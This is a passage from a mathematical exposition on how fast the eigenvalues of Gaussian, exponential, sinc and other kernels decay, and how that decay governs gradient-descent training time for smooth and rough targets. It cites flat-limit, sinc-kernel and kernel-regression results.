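$$\frac{(n!)^4}{(2n)!^2\,(2n+1)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda_{n+1}\approx\frac{(n!)^3}{(2n)!^2\,(2n+1)\,\ell^{2n}} .$$

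Doubling ℓ divides the second eigenvalue by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 64.

Barthelmé and Usevich (2019) prove the corresponding result for kernel matrices in *Spectral Properties of Kernel Matrices in the Flat Limit*. They fix any set of N distinct points and stretch the kernel until it is almost flat across them. For a smooth kernel, the leading term of each eigenvalue is a product of two ratios of determinants, one built from the points and one from the kernel's derivatives at zero. The eigenvectors approach the polynomials that are orthogonal over those points. If the points fill [0,1] evenly, the sums over points become integrals, and dividing the eigenvalues by N gives the formula above. For the Gaussian kernel, the paper's printed matrix of derivatives has −10/3 where its own formula gives +10/3. With the minus sign, the fourth eigenvalue would be negative.

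The table compares the formula with the true eigenvalues for ℓ = 1 and uniform inputs, and with the bound that holds for all inputs.

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Large-ℓ formula | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.000052 | 0.00006 | 0.0026 |
| 5 | 0.00000083 | 0.0000009 | 0.00016 |

The formula is only about 13% too high from the second mode on, even though a length scale equal to the interval's length is not especially long. Most of this error comes from setting exp(−y²/(2ℓ²)) to 1. High Legendre polynomials have most of their weight near the ends of the interval, where this factor is smallest, and correcting for it multiplies the later eigenvalues by about exp(−1/(8ℓ²)), which is 0.88 for ℓ = 1. The upper bound is nearly 200 times too high at the fifth mode, or about 20 times too high with the improvement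 for uniform inputs.

The fifth eigenvalue of the exponential kernel with c = 1 is 0.0123, roughly 15,000 times larger. Barthelmé and Usevich find the same contrast in the flat limit, where the kernel is a function of ε(x − x') and ε shrinks to zero. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel matrix then scale as 1, ε², ε⁴ and so on. For the exponential kernel, every eigenvalue after the first is proportional to ε, which agrees with the exact solution on the interval for small c. For a kernel of intermediate smoothness, the leading eigenvalues scale as the Gaussian's do, and the rest all scale with the same power of ε. The number of leading eigenvalues depends on the kernel's smoothness.

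*Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (Barthelmé, Amblard and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to a method that treats the regression target as a random function whose correlations are given by a kernel. As the length scale and the assumed size of the target grow together, the fit with a Gaussian kernel approaches an ordinary polynomial fit, while the fit with a kernel of limited smoothness approaches a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces.

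### One formula for inputs and frequencies

The determinant built from the kernel's derivatives has a simple meaning for stationary kernels, because the derivatives at zero are, up to sign, the moments of the frequency distribution. For a probability density p, let $m_n(p)$ be the smallest possible mean square of a polynomial that starts with xⁿ, over all choices of the lower coefficients. Let p be the density of the inputs and q the density of the network's random frequencies, which is the spectral density divided by 2π. When the frequencies are low compared with the inverse length of the interval, Barthelmé and Usevich's formula becomes

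$$\lambda_{n+1}\approx\frac{m_n(p)\,m_n(q)}{(n!)^2}.$$

Inputs and frequencies enter in the same way. Widening either distribution by a factor of two multiplies $\lambda_{n+1}$ by 4ⁿ.

For Gaussian frequencies with standard deviation 1/ℓ, $m_n(q)=n!/\ell^{2n}$, which recovers the formula for the Gaussian kernel. The cosine kernel has only the frequencies b and −b. For this kernel, $m_1=b^2$, so $\lambda_2\approx b^2/12$, the value found earlier for small b. Because x² − b² vanishes at both frequencies, $m_2=0$, which agrees with the third eigenvalue being zero. The formula does not apply to the exponential kernel, because its frequencies follow a Cauchy distribution, which has no finite variance.

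### How fast the tail falls

By Stirling's approximation for factorials, the large-ℓ formula behaves for large n like

$$\lambda_{n+1}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{4\sqrt n}\Big(\frac{e}{16\,\ell^2n}\Big)^{n}.$$

The logarithm of 1/λ therefore grows like n log n. Harold Widom's 1964 paper on integral equations gives this leading behaviour for the Gaussian kernel on an interval at any fixed length scale.

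Two inequalities confirm it. The power series bound shows that −log $\lambda_n$ is at least n log n minus a multiple of n. For the upper bound, we keep only the first n terms of the series. Dropping positive semidefinite terms cannot raise the eigenvalues, so $\lambda_n$ is at least the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the remaining sum. For large n, this is at least 1/((n − 1)! ℓ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) times a factor that measures how close the powers of y are to being linearly dependent. That factor shrinks only geometrically, so −log $\lambda_n$ is at most n log n plus a multiple of n.

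The lower bound of Dommel and Pichler (2024), in *On the Approximation of Kernel functions*, is explicit but much weaker. In the notation used here it is

$$\lambda_n\ge\frac{C}{n}\,e^{-4\pi^2\ell^2(n-1)^2},$$

where C depends only on ℓ. They compare the n-th eigenvalue with the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix for n random points, which is tiny because some of the points nearly always lie close together. For ℓ = 1, the bound falls by a factor of about e²⁷⁶ between the fourth mode and the fifth, while the eigenvalue itself falls by a factor of 63.

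Dommel and Pichler use their lower bound on the eigenvalues to control the size of the eigenfunctions. A standard inequality allows the maximum of the $n$-th eigenfunction to grow like $1/\sqrt{\lambda_n}$, which is faster than exponential. They prove that on $[0,1]$ it grows at most like $\log(1/\lambda_n)$, which is at most of order $n^2$ by their lower bound. The sharper estimate of the eigenvalues improves this to $n \log n$. The true growth may be slower still, since in the limit of long length scales the $n$-th eigenfunction is a Legendre polynomial whose largest value, at the ends of the interval, is $\sqrt{2n-1}$.

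For short length scales the spectrum has two parts. The first modes roughly follow the spectral density, as Widom's counting rule suggests, and the n-th eigenvalue is near

$$S(n\pi)=\ell\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\pi^2\ell^2n^2/2}.$$

This can't continue, because the exponent n² grows faster than n log n. Far enough out, the eigenvalues are much larger than the spectral density at frequency nπ because the interval has edges. A function that oscillates quickly on [0,1] can be a piece of a function on the whole line that contains only low frequencies, if the full function becomes very large outside the interval. The two laws cross near n = 0.14/ℓ², or about the 14th mode for ℓ = 0.1.

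Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, show how general this edge effect is. Their effective dimension is a soft count of the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix that exceed a threshold. They take its maximum over all placements of N points and study how it grows with a, the number of points divided by the threshold. For spectral densities that fall like exp(−τ|ω|^γ) on an interval, the rates are sharp up to constant factors:

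| Exponent γ | Growth of the largest effective dimension |
|---|---|
| up to 1 | $(\log a)^{1/\gamma}$ |
| above 1, including the Gaussian (γ = 2) | $\log a/\log\log a$ |

If −log $\lambda_n$ grows like n log n, the number of eigenvalues above 1/a is about log a/log log a, which matches the second row. Above γ = 1, a faster decay of the spectral density changes only the constant multiplying n log n. For these densities $m_n(q)$ grows like $n^{2n/\gamma}$, up to geometric factors, so the formula with $m_n(q)$ suggests that −log $\lambda_n$ grows like 2(1 − 1/γ)·n log n. The coefficient is zero at γ = 1, where the decay is geometric, and 1 for the Gaussian.

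### Gaussian inputs on the whole line

The eigenvalues have a simple closed form if the inputs have a Gaussian density on the whole line. Dommel and Pichler credit Shi, Belkin and Yu (2009) with an explicit solution of this case in terms of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for the Gaussian weight.

Let the inputs have mean zero and standard deviation s. The integral operator weights each input by its density, so it multiplies a function by two Gaussians, one from the kernel and one from the density, and integrates. Applied to exp(−qx²), it gives a Gaussian again, and for one positive value of q it returns exactly the same Gaussian multiplied by a number $\lambda_1$. Now apply it to xᵏexp(−qx²). Under the integral, x' follows a Gaussian distribution whose mean is ρx, for a constant ρ between 0 and 1. The average of x'ᵏ is therefore ρᵏxᵏ plus lower powers of x, and the operator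 returns

$$\lambda_1\big(\rho^kx^k+\text{lower powers}\big)\,e^{-qx^2}.$$

In the basis of these functions the operator is a triangular matrix, and the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, $\lambda_1\rho^k$. Since they must add up to K(0) = 1,

$$\lambda_n=(1-\rho)\,\rho^{\,n-1},\qquad\rho=\frac{\sqrt{1+4s^2/\ell^2}-1}{\sqrt{1+4s^2/\ell^2}+1}.$$

The eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, in a rescaled variable, times exp(−qx²).

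For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues decay only geometrically. A fair comparison with uniform inputs on [0,1] uses the same standard deviation, s = 1/√12. With ℓ = 1, each eigenvalue is then ρ = 0.072 times the previous one.

| Mode | Uniform inputs on [0,1] | Gaussian inputs, same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.928 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 0.0048 |
| 4 | 0.000052 | 0.00034 |
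| 5 | 0.00000083 | 0.000025 |

The first two eigenvalues barely depend on the shape of the input density, but the fifth is 30 times larger for Gaussian inputs than for uniform inputs, and the tenth is nearly a million times larger. The difference comes from rare inputs far from the centre, where a high power of x is very large. No combination of lower powers can match it both there and near the centre. In the formula with two densities, $m_n(p)$ is n! s²ⁿ for Gaussian inputs and shrinks roughly like 16⁻ⁿ for uniform inputs on [0,1]. The n! cancels the factorial that makes the eigenvalues decay faster than geometrically on the interval.

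When s is much larger than ℓ, the counting rule gives the same result. The region where p(x)S(ω) exceeds ε is an ellipse whose area grows like log(1/ε), so the rule predicts about (s/ℓ)·log(1/ε) eigenvalues above ε. The predicted eigenvalues therefore decay geometrically with ratio exp(−ℓ/s), which ρ also approaches.

Textbooks often analyze the Gaussian kernel using Hermite functions, but applying the resulting geometric law to inputs on a bounded interval overestimates the tail eigenvalues by a factor that grows without limit.

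### Computing the eigenvalues numerically

The standard numerical method replaces the integral by a weighted sum over N points $y_i$ with weights $w_i$. The eigenvalues of the matrix with entries $\sqrt{w_i}\,K(y_i-y_j)\sqrt{w_j}$ then approximate those of the kernel. In Gauss–Legendre quadrature, the points and weights make the sum exact for all polynomials of degree up to 2N − 1. A Gaussian kernel with ℓ near 1 is so close to a polynomial of low degree that a few points are enough.

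With three points, the calculation can be done by hand. The points are the midpoint, with weight 4/9, and two points 0.387 on either side of it, with weight 5/18 each. For ℓ = 1, the three approximate eigenvalues are 0.9254, 0.0720 and 0.0026, and the true values are 0.9254, 0.0721 and 0.0024. Three random points would be far less accurate.

For random points, the error still shrinks with the eigenvalue. Araya Valdivia (2018), in *Relative concentration bounds for the spectrum of kernel matrices*, proves that, under a condition on the kernel's expansion, the error in the i-th eigenvalue is at most a multiple of that eigenvalue divided by √N, once N is large enough for that i. The general 1/√N bound does not shrink with the eigenvalue.

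Rounding error limits how many eigenvalues can be computed accurately, however many points are used. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the computed eigenvalues have errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest one. For ℓ = 1 the ninth eigenvalue is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the tenth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the tenth and all later computed values are noise, and some may be negative. Barthelmé and Usevich saw this in their test with ten random points, where the smallest computed eigenvalues scattered while the values from their formula continued smoothly. According to Barthelmé and colleagues, the same problem can hide the best length scale in Gaussian process regression, because software can't handle the nearly flat kernels that would fit best.

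One remedy is to compute with more digits. Another is to use the terms of the power series to build a factor A with K = AAᵀ, then compute the singular values of A, whose squares are the eigenvalues of K. With errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ in the singular values, this method can resolve eigenvalues down to about 10⁻³², so for ℓ = 1 it reaches about the 16th mode instead of the ninth.

### The sinc kernel: a block, a drop and a very fast tail

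Networks whose frequencies are uniform between −B and B have the sinc kernel sin(Bu)/(Bu). Its spectral density is π/B up to the frequency B and zero above it, so the counting rule gives about B/π eigenvalues close to π/B, with the rest zero. The true spectrum is close to this. For B = 100, about 32 eigenvalues lie near 0.031, and they add up to nearly 1, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

No eigenvalue is zero, even though the kernel contains no frequency above B, because sums of waves with frequencies below B can approximate any continuous function on [0,1]. To approximate a fast oscillation, the waves must nearly cancel one another inside the interval, and the eigenvalue of such a sum is tiny.

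The eigenfunctions of this kernel are the prolate spheroidal wave functions, which Slepian, Landau and Pollak introduced into signal processing. Slepian and Pollak found that these functions also solve an ordinary differential equation. Software can compute them from that equation because its eigenvalues are well separated, whereas the kernel has a block of nearly equal eigenvalues. As B tends to zero, the eigenfunctions become Legendre polynomials, as they do for the Gaussian kernel.

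In *Non-Asymptotic Behaviour of the Spectrum of the Sinc Kernel Operator*, Bonami, Jaming and Karoui (2018) prove explicit bounds for each part of the spectrum. Let $\mu_n=(B/\pi)\lambda_n$, so that the block lies near 1, and let $c=B/2$.

- In the block, for n − 1 up to c/2.7, $\mu_n$ is below 1 by at most $\frac{7}{\sqrt c}\frac{(2c)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}e^{-c}$. For B = 100 this places the first 19 eigenvalues within 3% of π/100, and the first six within about one part in 10¹³.
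- Just after the drop, for c of at least 22, $\mu_n$ falls at least exponentially, at a rate proportional to 1/log c.
- In the tail, for n − 1 above ec/2, $\mu_n\le\big(\frac{ec}{2n}\big)^{2n-1}$.

The tail bound is loose. Widom's asymptotic formula for this kernel has 4(n − ½) where the bound has 2n, so its value is smaller by a factor that grows like 4ⁿ. Either way, −log $\lambda_n$ grows like 2n log n, twice as fast as for the Gaussian.

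The drop between block and tail is narrow. Landau and Widom proved that, for a fixed threshold δ, the number of scaled eigenvalues above δ is

$$\frac B\pi+\frac1{\pi^2}\log\!\Big(\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\Big)\log B$$

up to an error that is small compared with log B. The formula does not cover thresholds that shrink as B grows, and these matter for anyone who wants to know where the eigenvalues become negligible. Azimifard (2026), in *Uniform sine-kernel determinant asymptotics, tail-side quantiles, and prolate eigenvalue bounds*, settles the case where δ shrinks like a power of 1/B. With M = B/π and L = log((1 − δ)/δ), the number of scaled eigenvalues above δ is

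$$M+\frac{L}{\pi^2}\log\frac{4\pi^2M}{L}$$

with an error of at most a constant times log M + L, for L of at least 6 and at most a fixed multiple of log M. The number above 1 − δ is given by the same expression with a minus sign, over a wider range of L, so the drop is symmetric about M to this accuracy.

For δ = 0.001, the main terms put about 7 eigenvalues inside the drop when B = 100 and about 10 when B = 1,000. These counts are rough because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. The block grows much faster over the same range, from 32 eigenvalues to 318.

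### Smooth kernels under any input distribution

The power series bound for the Gaussian kernel does not depend on where the inputs lie in the interval. Belkin (2018), in *Approximation beats concentration*, proves a similar result for a whole class of kernels. The kernel must be a function f of the squared distance between inputs, and the l-th derivative of f must be at most l! Mˡ for some constant M and all large l. The Gaussian qualifies, and so do the inverse multiquadrics $(c^2+|x-x'|^2)^{-\alpha}$. The exponential kernel does not, because of its kink. For inputs in a bounded region with d coordinates,

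$$\lambda_n\le C'\exp\!\big(-C\,n^{1/d}\big),$$

where C and C' depend on the kernel and the region but not on the distribution of the inputs.

The proof uses an interpolation theorem. The values of any function in the kernel's RKHS at n points on a regular grid determine the function up to an error that is exponentially small in the inverse of the grid spacing. In d dimensions the spacing is of order $n^{-1/d}$. The integral operator maps every square-integrable function into the RKHS, so interpolating its output on the grid approximates the operator by one with at most n nonzero eigenvalues, with an exponentially small error. All but n of the original eigenvalues must then be smaller than that error. The grid doesn't depend on the data, so the constants don't depend on the input distribution.

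On an interval, d = 1 and the bound is geometric. Belkin notes that the Gaussian kernel gains an extra logarithm in the exponent, which again gives n log n. The kernel 1/(c² + u²) allows no such improvement because its spectral density falls like exp(−c|ω|). This is the γ = 1 case in the results of Janz and colleagues, where decay on the interval is geometric and no faster.

The bound holds for kernel matrices of every size, because a finite data set also defines a distribution. For the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1 and any N points in [0,1], however they are placed, the power series bound shows that the tenth eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, divided by N, is at most about 10⁻¹¹. The 1/√N sampling bound guarantees a value this small only when N is at least about 10²².

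The result gives only an upper bound on the eigenvalues. They can be far smaller if the inputs are concentrated in a small part of the region, and if the inputs take only five distinct values, the sixth eigenvalue is zero. The region must also be bounded. For Gaussian inputs on the whole line, the ratio ρ approaches 1 as their spread grows, so no single pair of constants works for every distribution on the line.

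## How eigenvalue decay sets training time for smooth and rough functions

Suppose that the training data are unlimited and free of noise, and that the network's output starts at zero. The law exp(−λ_n t) then gives the mean squared error at any later time:

$$E(t)=\sum_nc_n^2\,e^{-2\lambda_nt},$$

where $c_n$ is the coefficient of the target on mode n. For noisy data, *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) adds a second sum that grows during training. The kernel's eigenvalues determine how many modes training has learned by time t. The error that remains also depends on how much of the target lies in the other modes.

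### The number of modes learned by time t

The error in mode n falls to 37% of its starting value by time $1/\lambda_n$, so by time t training has learned roughly the modes with eigenvalues above 1/t. For the exponential kernel on [0,1], $\lambda_n$ approaches $2c/(\pi^2n^2)$, so training has learned about $\sqrt{2ct}/\pi$ modes. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues approach $1/(\pi^3n^2)$, so training has learned about $0.18\sqrt t$ modes.

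For the Gaussian kernel on an interval, only about log t / log log t eigenvalues exceed 1/t, so training for time t learns only about that many modes.

| Time t | Exponential kernel, c = 1 | Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 modes | 2 modes |
| 10,000 | 46 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 451 | 4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 14,200 | 6 |

The fifth mode takes about 80 time units under the exponential kernel and about 1.2 million under the Gaussian.

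The threshold 1/t separates learned from unlearned modes more sharply for the Gaussian kernel than for the kernel with 1/n² decay. A mode has lost 99% of its squared error when $\lambda_nt$ is 2.3 and only 1% when $\lambda_nt$ is 0.005. Under 1/n² decay, the mode numbers n at which these two values occur differ by a factor of 21, so many modes are partly learned at any moment. For the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, successive eigenvalues differ by factors of 60 or more from the fourth mode on, so only one or two modes are partly learned at a time, and the error falls in steps with long flat stretches between them.

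### Finitely smooth targets on a circle

All stationary kernels on a circle share the same eigenfunctions, so a target has the same coefficients under each of them. Take the circle of length 1, and wrap around it the exponential kernel with c = 10 and the Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.1. Both have a range of about a tenth of the circle, and the eigenvalues of each add up to 1 within 0.01%. The eigenvalues at frequency k, counted in full waves, are

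$$\mu_k=\frac{20}{4\pi^2k^2+100}\quad\text{(exponential)},\qquad\mu_k=0.25\,e^{-0.197k^2}\quad\text{(Gaussian)}.$$

The Gaussian kernel has larger eigenvalues than the exponential kernel at frequencies 0, 1 and 2. Their eigenvalues are nearly equal at frequency 3, and the exponential kernel's are larger at higher frequencies.

Suppose the target's coefficient at frequency k shrinks in size like $k^{-q}$. A function with jumps has q = 1, and a function with corners but no jumps has q = 2. Once training has learned the frequencies up to k, the remaining squared error is of order $k^{-(2q-1)}$. With the exponential kernel, training for time t learns frequencies up to order √t, so the squared error falls like $t^{-(q-1/2)}$. With the Gaussian kernel on a circle, it learns frequencies only up to order √(log t), so the squared error falls like $(\log t)^{-(q-1/2)}$.

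The difference is large for a square wave, which equals 1 on half of the circle and −1 on the other half. The squared error starts at 1.

| Time t | Exponential kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00036 | 0.050 |

Between these two times the exponential kernel extends its reach from frequency 22 to frequency 711, and the Gaussian from 5 to 7.

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, give the constant as well as the exponent. If $\lambda_n$ approaches $\Lambda n^{-\nu}$ and the squared coefficients from mode n onwards add up to about $Kn^{-\kappa}$, then for large t

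$$E(t)\approx K\,\Gamma\!\Big(1+\frac\kappa\nu\Big)(2\Lambda t)^{-\kappa/\nu},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. (Their loss is half of E.) For ReLU networks and inputs with d coordinates, a target that jumps across a smooth boundary gives the exponent 1/(d+1), which is ½ on an interval. For one hidden layer with standard Gaussian initial weights and biases, and uniform inputs on [0,1], their result makes the squared error left by a jump of height Δ about 0.35Δ²/√t. With Δ = 1 it falls to 0.01 at about time 1,250 and to 0.001 only at about time 125,000.

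They tested the exponents on networks with 3,000 hidden units and 10,000 data points in two and four dimensions, and the measured loss followed the predicted slopes. Their theory doesn't predict the individual exponents for images of handwritten digits, so they fitted them, getting 1.35 for the eigenvalues and 0.33 for the coefficients. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.24, which is close to the measured loss exponent of 0.26.

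Slower eigenvalue decay also helps with a fixed target, because a smaller ν makes the exponent κ/ν larger. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same task as appearing easier for a model of higher capacity, meaning one with slower eigenvalue decay. The comparison assumes that the target's coefficients fall equally fast in the modes of both kernels. This is automatic for kernels on a circle, but not for kernels on an interval.

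### An analytic target

An analytic function equals its own Taylor series near every point, and on a circle its Fourier coefficients fall at least geometrically. It would be natural to expect a very smooth kernel to learn such a function faster. The function

$$f(x)=\frac{3}{5-4\cos2\pi x}=1+2\sum_{k\ge1}2^{-k}\cos2\pi kx$$

is a single smooth bump, and it contradicts this expectation.

| Time t | Squared error, exponential kernel | Squared error, Gaussian kernel |
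|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.00015 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00054 |

The Gaussian kernel has the lower error at first because it learns frequencies 0 to 2 faster. After that, its error barely falls. To match the error that the exponential kernel reaches by time 1,000, it must learn frequency 15, which takes a time of more than 10²⁰.

The general rates follow from the error term for frequency k, which is $2\cdot4^{-k}e^{-2\mu_kt}$. Under the exponential kernel, $\mu_k$ is close to $0.51/k^2$ for large k, so the term is roughly exp(−1.39k − 1.01t/k²). Training has already removed most of the error at low frequencies, and the target contains little of the high ones, so the largest term lies between them, at a frequency proportional to $t^{1/3}$. The total error falls like exp(−2.4 t^{1/3}) up to slowly varying factors. Under the Gaussian kernel,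 the highest learned frequency is proportional to √(log t), and the error is about $4^{-k}$ at that frequency. The error is therefore roughly exp(−3.1√(log t)), which falls more slowly than any power of t.

Fast eigenvalue decay therefore does not make smooth functions quick to learn. The Gaussian kernel keeps its advantage permanently only for targets containing only frequencies 0, 1 and 2. That advantage comes from its larger leading eigenvalues, because decay beyond frequency 2 doesn't affect such targets.

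### Targets inside the RKHS

For a target in the kernel's RKHS there is a guarantee that covers every kernel and every domain. Write each term of E(t) as a product:

$$E(t)=\sum_n\frac{c_n^2}{\lambda_n}\;\lambda_ne^{-2\lambda_nt}.$$

The function $\lambda e^{-2\lambda t}$ is largest at λ = 1/(2t), where it equals 1/(2et). Replacing the second factor by this maximum leaves the squared RKHS norm:

$$E(t)\le\frac{\|f\|^2}{2et}.$$

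The bound is exact at time t for a target that consists of a single mode with eigenvalue 1/(2t). For any fixed target it eventually becomes loose, because t·E(t) tends to zero. Each term of the sum, multiplied by t, tends to zero as t grows, and the bound keeps the tail of the multiplied sum small uniformly in t.

The guarantee has the same form for all kernels, but the norm in it depends on the kernel. The analytic bump above has finite norm for the exponential kernel but infinite norm for the Gaussian kernel, for which the sum of $4^{-k}/\mu_k$ diverges.

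A kernel whose RKHS contains a target is not always the kernel that learns it fastest. For example, suppose the target's squared coefficient at frequency k is $\mu_k/k^2$, where $\mu_k$ is the Gaussian kernel's eigenvalue. This target lies in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS, but at each time $t=1/\mu_k$ the Gaussian kernel still leaves an error of order $1/(k^2t)$. The error is therefore $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors, at arbitrarily late times. The exponential kernel reduces the error on the same target faster, roughly like $\exp(-0.9\sqrt{t})$.

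### What the ends of an interval change

On [0,1], smoothness inside the interval is not enough for fast learning, as the exponential kernel shows. Its eigenfunctions satisfy $g_n''=-\omega_n^2g_n$, with $g_n'(0)=c\,g_n(0)$ and $g_n'(1)=-c\,g_n(1)$. Replace $g_n$ by $-g_n''/\omega_n^2$ in the integral for the coefficient and integrate by parts twice. For a target f with a continuous second derivative,

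$$c_n=\frac1{\omega_n^2}\Big[\big(f'(1)+c f(1)\big)g_n(1)-\big(f'(0)-c f(0)\big)g_n(0)-\int_0^1f''g_n\,dx\Big].$$

The integral tends to zero as n grows, but the end values $g_n(0)$ and $g_n(1)$ approach ±√2. The coefficients therefore fall only like 1/n², unless the target satisfies the same end conditions as the eigenfunctions.

The straight line f(x) = x doesn't satisfy them. For c = 1 its coefficients are $g_n(1)/\omega_n^2$ for odd n and $3g_n(1)/\omega_n^2$ for even n. Their squares average $10/\omega_n^4$ for large n, so the part of the target beyond mode n has squared size proportional to n⁻³. With κ = 3 and ν = 2 the formula of Velikanov and Yarotsky gives

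$$E(t)\approx0.18\,t^{-3/2}.$$

Adding up the modes at t = 100 gives 0.00018, in agreement. The squared RKHS norm of the line is 7/6, so the general bound at that time is 0.0021, about twelve times the sum.

The function 1 + cx(1 − x) satisfies both end conditions. Its second derivative is constant, its coefficients fall like 1/n⁴, and its squared error falls like $t^{-7/2}$. On a circle, the line f(x) = x has a jump where the ends meet, and its squared error falls only like $t^{-1/2}$. How quickly a network learns a given formula can therefore depend on the domain.

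The first two eigenfunctions of the Gaussian kernel on [0,1] are nearly a constant and a line, so this kernel might seem better suited to a straight line. The squared errors for f(x) = x, with c = 1 and ℓ = 1, are as follows.

| Time t | Exponential kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0073 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.00052 | 0.00037 |
| 100 | 0.00018 | 0.00026 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.00003 |

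The Gaussian kernel learns the line faster at first, but the exponential kernel soon overtakes it and ends up far ahead. The first two Gaussian eigenfunctions are slightly curved, so a small part of the line falls on the third and fourth modes. The fourth mode's share is only 0.00008 out of 0.33, but learning it takes a training time of about 19,000.

The ends of the interval can also make eigenvalue measurements based on Fourier waves misleading. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, computed the tangent kernel of a four-layer tanh network with 128 units per layer on 256 points of [0,1]. For each wave φ, he calculated the double integral of φ(x)K(x, x')φ(x'), which is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the wave lies in each mode. These averages fell like $k^{-2.01}$, and he presents this as the eigenvalue decay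 expected for smooth activations.

The ends of the interval produce an exponent of 2 for any smooth kernel. Integration by parts shows that the average for a sine wave with k full periods approaches

$$\frac{K(0,0)-2K(0,1)+K(1,1)}{2\pi^2k^2}.$$

The true eigenvalues of a tanh network's kernel fall at least geometrically, since tanh is analytic. A fast sine wave on [0,1] isn't an eigenfunction. It contains a little of the leading modes, whose large eigenvalues dominate its average eigenvalue.

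Duraisamy also trained the network on a sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude. The wave with 15 periods took 158 times as many iterations as the wave with one period, which is less than the factor of 225 that 1/k² decay predicts. The experiment confirms that the network learns high frequencies slowly, but it does not establish a power law for the eigenvalues.

### Ma and Belkin's theorem

Ma and Belkin (2017), in *Diving into the shallows*, prove a general limit on gradient descent with smooth kernels. They consider regression with squared loss, a fixed step size and unlimited data from a density on a bounded, closed region. The kernel has derivatives of every order, so its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of 1/n.

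By the theorem, if gradient descent can bring the root-mean-square error on a target below ε in at most $\varepsilon^{-M}$ steps, for some fixed M and every small ε, then the target's coefficients must fall faster than any power of n.

The step size can't exceed $2/\lambda_1$, so after s steps at least about a third of the error remains in any mode with an eigenvalue below $\lambda_1/(2s)$. If the total error is below ε after $s=\varepsilon^{-M}$ steps, the coefficients on all those modes must be below about 3ε. For any N, the eigenvalues fall faster than $n^{-NM}$, so these modes include every mode beyond a multiple of $\varepsilon^{-1/N}$. The coefficient on mode n is therefore at most of order $n^{-N}$ for every N.

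Inferring a target's smoothness from its coefficients also requires assuming that the derivatives of the n-th eigenfunction grow no faster than a power of n, as they do on the circle. Under this assumption, Ma and Belkin conclude that only infinitely differentiable targets can be learned in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε.

The converse is false. The analytic bump on the circle is infinitely differentiable, but under the Gaussian kernel its error falls more slowly than any power of t, so no polynomial number of steps suffices. Learning in a polynomial number of steps requires that the squared size of the part of the target beyond each mode be at most of the order of some power of that mode's eigenvalue. Faster eigenvalue decay makes this condition stricter.

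The theorem is consistent with the textbook result that gradient descent on a convex loss needs at most on the order of 1/ε steps, because that result assumes a minimiser of finite norm exists. For kernel regression, this means the target lies in the RKHS, where the bound $\|f\|^2/(2et)$ applies. Ma and Belkin make the same point about earlier work on early stopping, which found that a modest number of steps is enough. That work assumes the target lies in the range of some power of the integral operator, and for a smooth kernel every such function is itself very smooth. Classification targets often violate this assumption because they change abruptly at the border between classes.

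The limit also applies to finite data sets. By time t, the squared RKHS norm of the fitted function is at most 0.41t times the mean square of the target. For smooth kernels, Belkin bounds the capacity of a ball of functions with RKHS norm at most R. This capacity is the largest number of points at which functions from the ball can pass above or below chosen levels, by a margin γ, in every possible pattern. It grows only like a power of log(R/γ), so a polynomial increase in training time adds very little capacity to fit arbitrary data.

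### The step function and the experiments

Ma and Belkin illustrate the limit with a step function on a circle of length 2π. They use the heat kernel, a close relative of the Gaussian whose eigenvalue at frequency j is exp(−sj²), with s = 0.5. Increasing gradient descent from 100 steps to a million barely improved the fit, and a sum of 200 Fourier waves was far more accurate. The step function contains no even frequencies. Because the eigenvalues decay so quickly, gradient descent learns frequency 1 and most of frequency 3 in 100 steps, and continuing to a million steps adds only frequency 5.

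They estimate that learning the step function to an error of ε takes on the order of exp(s/ε²) steps. But they define ε as a root-mean-square error, which makes the exponent of order s/ε⁴. Frequencies above J hold about 0.4/J of the step function's squared size, so an error of ε requires learning frequencies up to a J of order 1/ε², and learning frequency J takes about exp(sJ²) steps.

On real data the effect was milder but still costly. They ran gradient descent on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and recorded the share of test images that the model misclassified:

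| Steps | Test error |
|---|---|
| 80 | 7.60% |
| 1,280 | 3.26% |
| 10,240 | 2.39% |
| 81,920 | 2.49% |

Gradient descent gave its best result after about as many steps as there were images. By then, it had used as much computation as solving the equations directly, which takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of images.

A narrower or rougher kernel would slow the eigenvalue decay, and Ma and Belkin tried both. On the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 5 (σ is the length scale) converged much faster than one with σ² = 25, but its best test error was higher, at 1.83% compared with 1.20%. The rougher exponential kernel was less accurate than the Gaussian on three of four data sets and slightly more accurate on the fourth, CIFAR-10.

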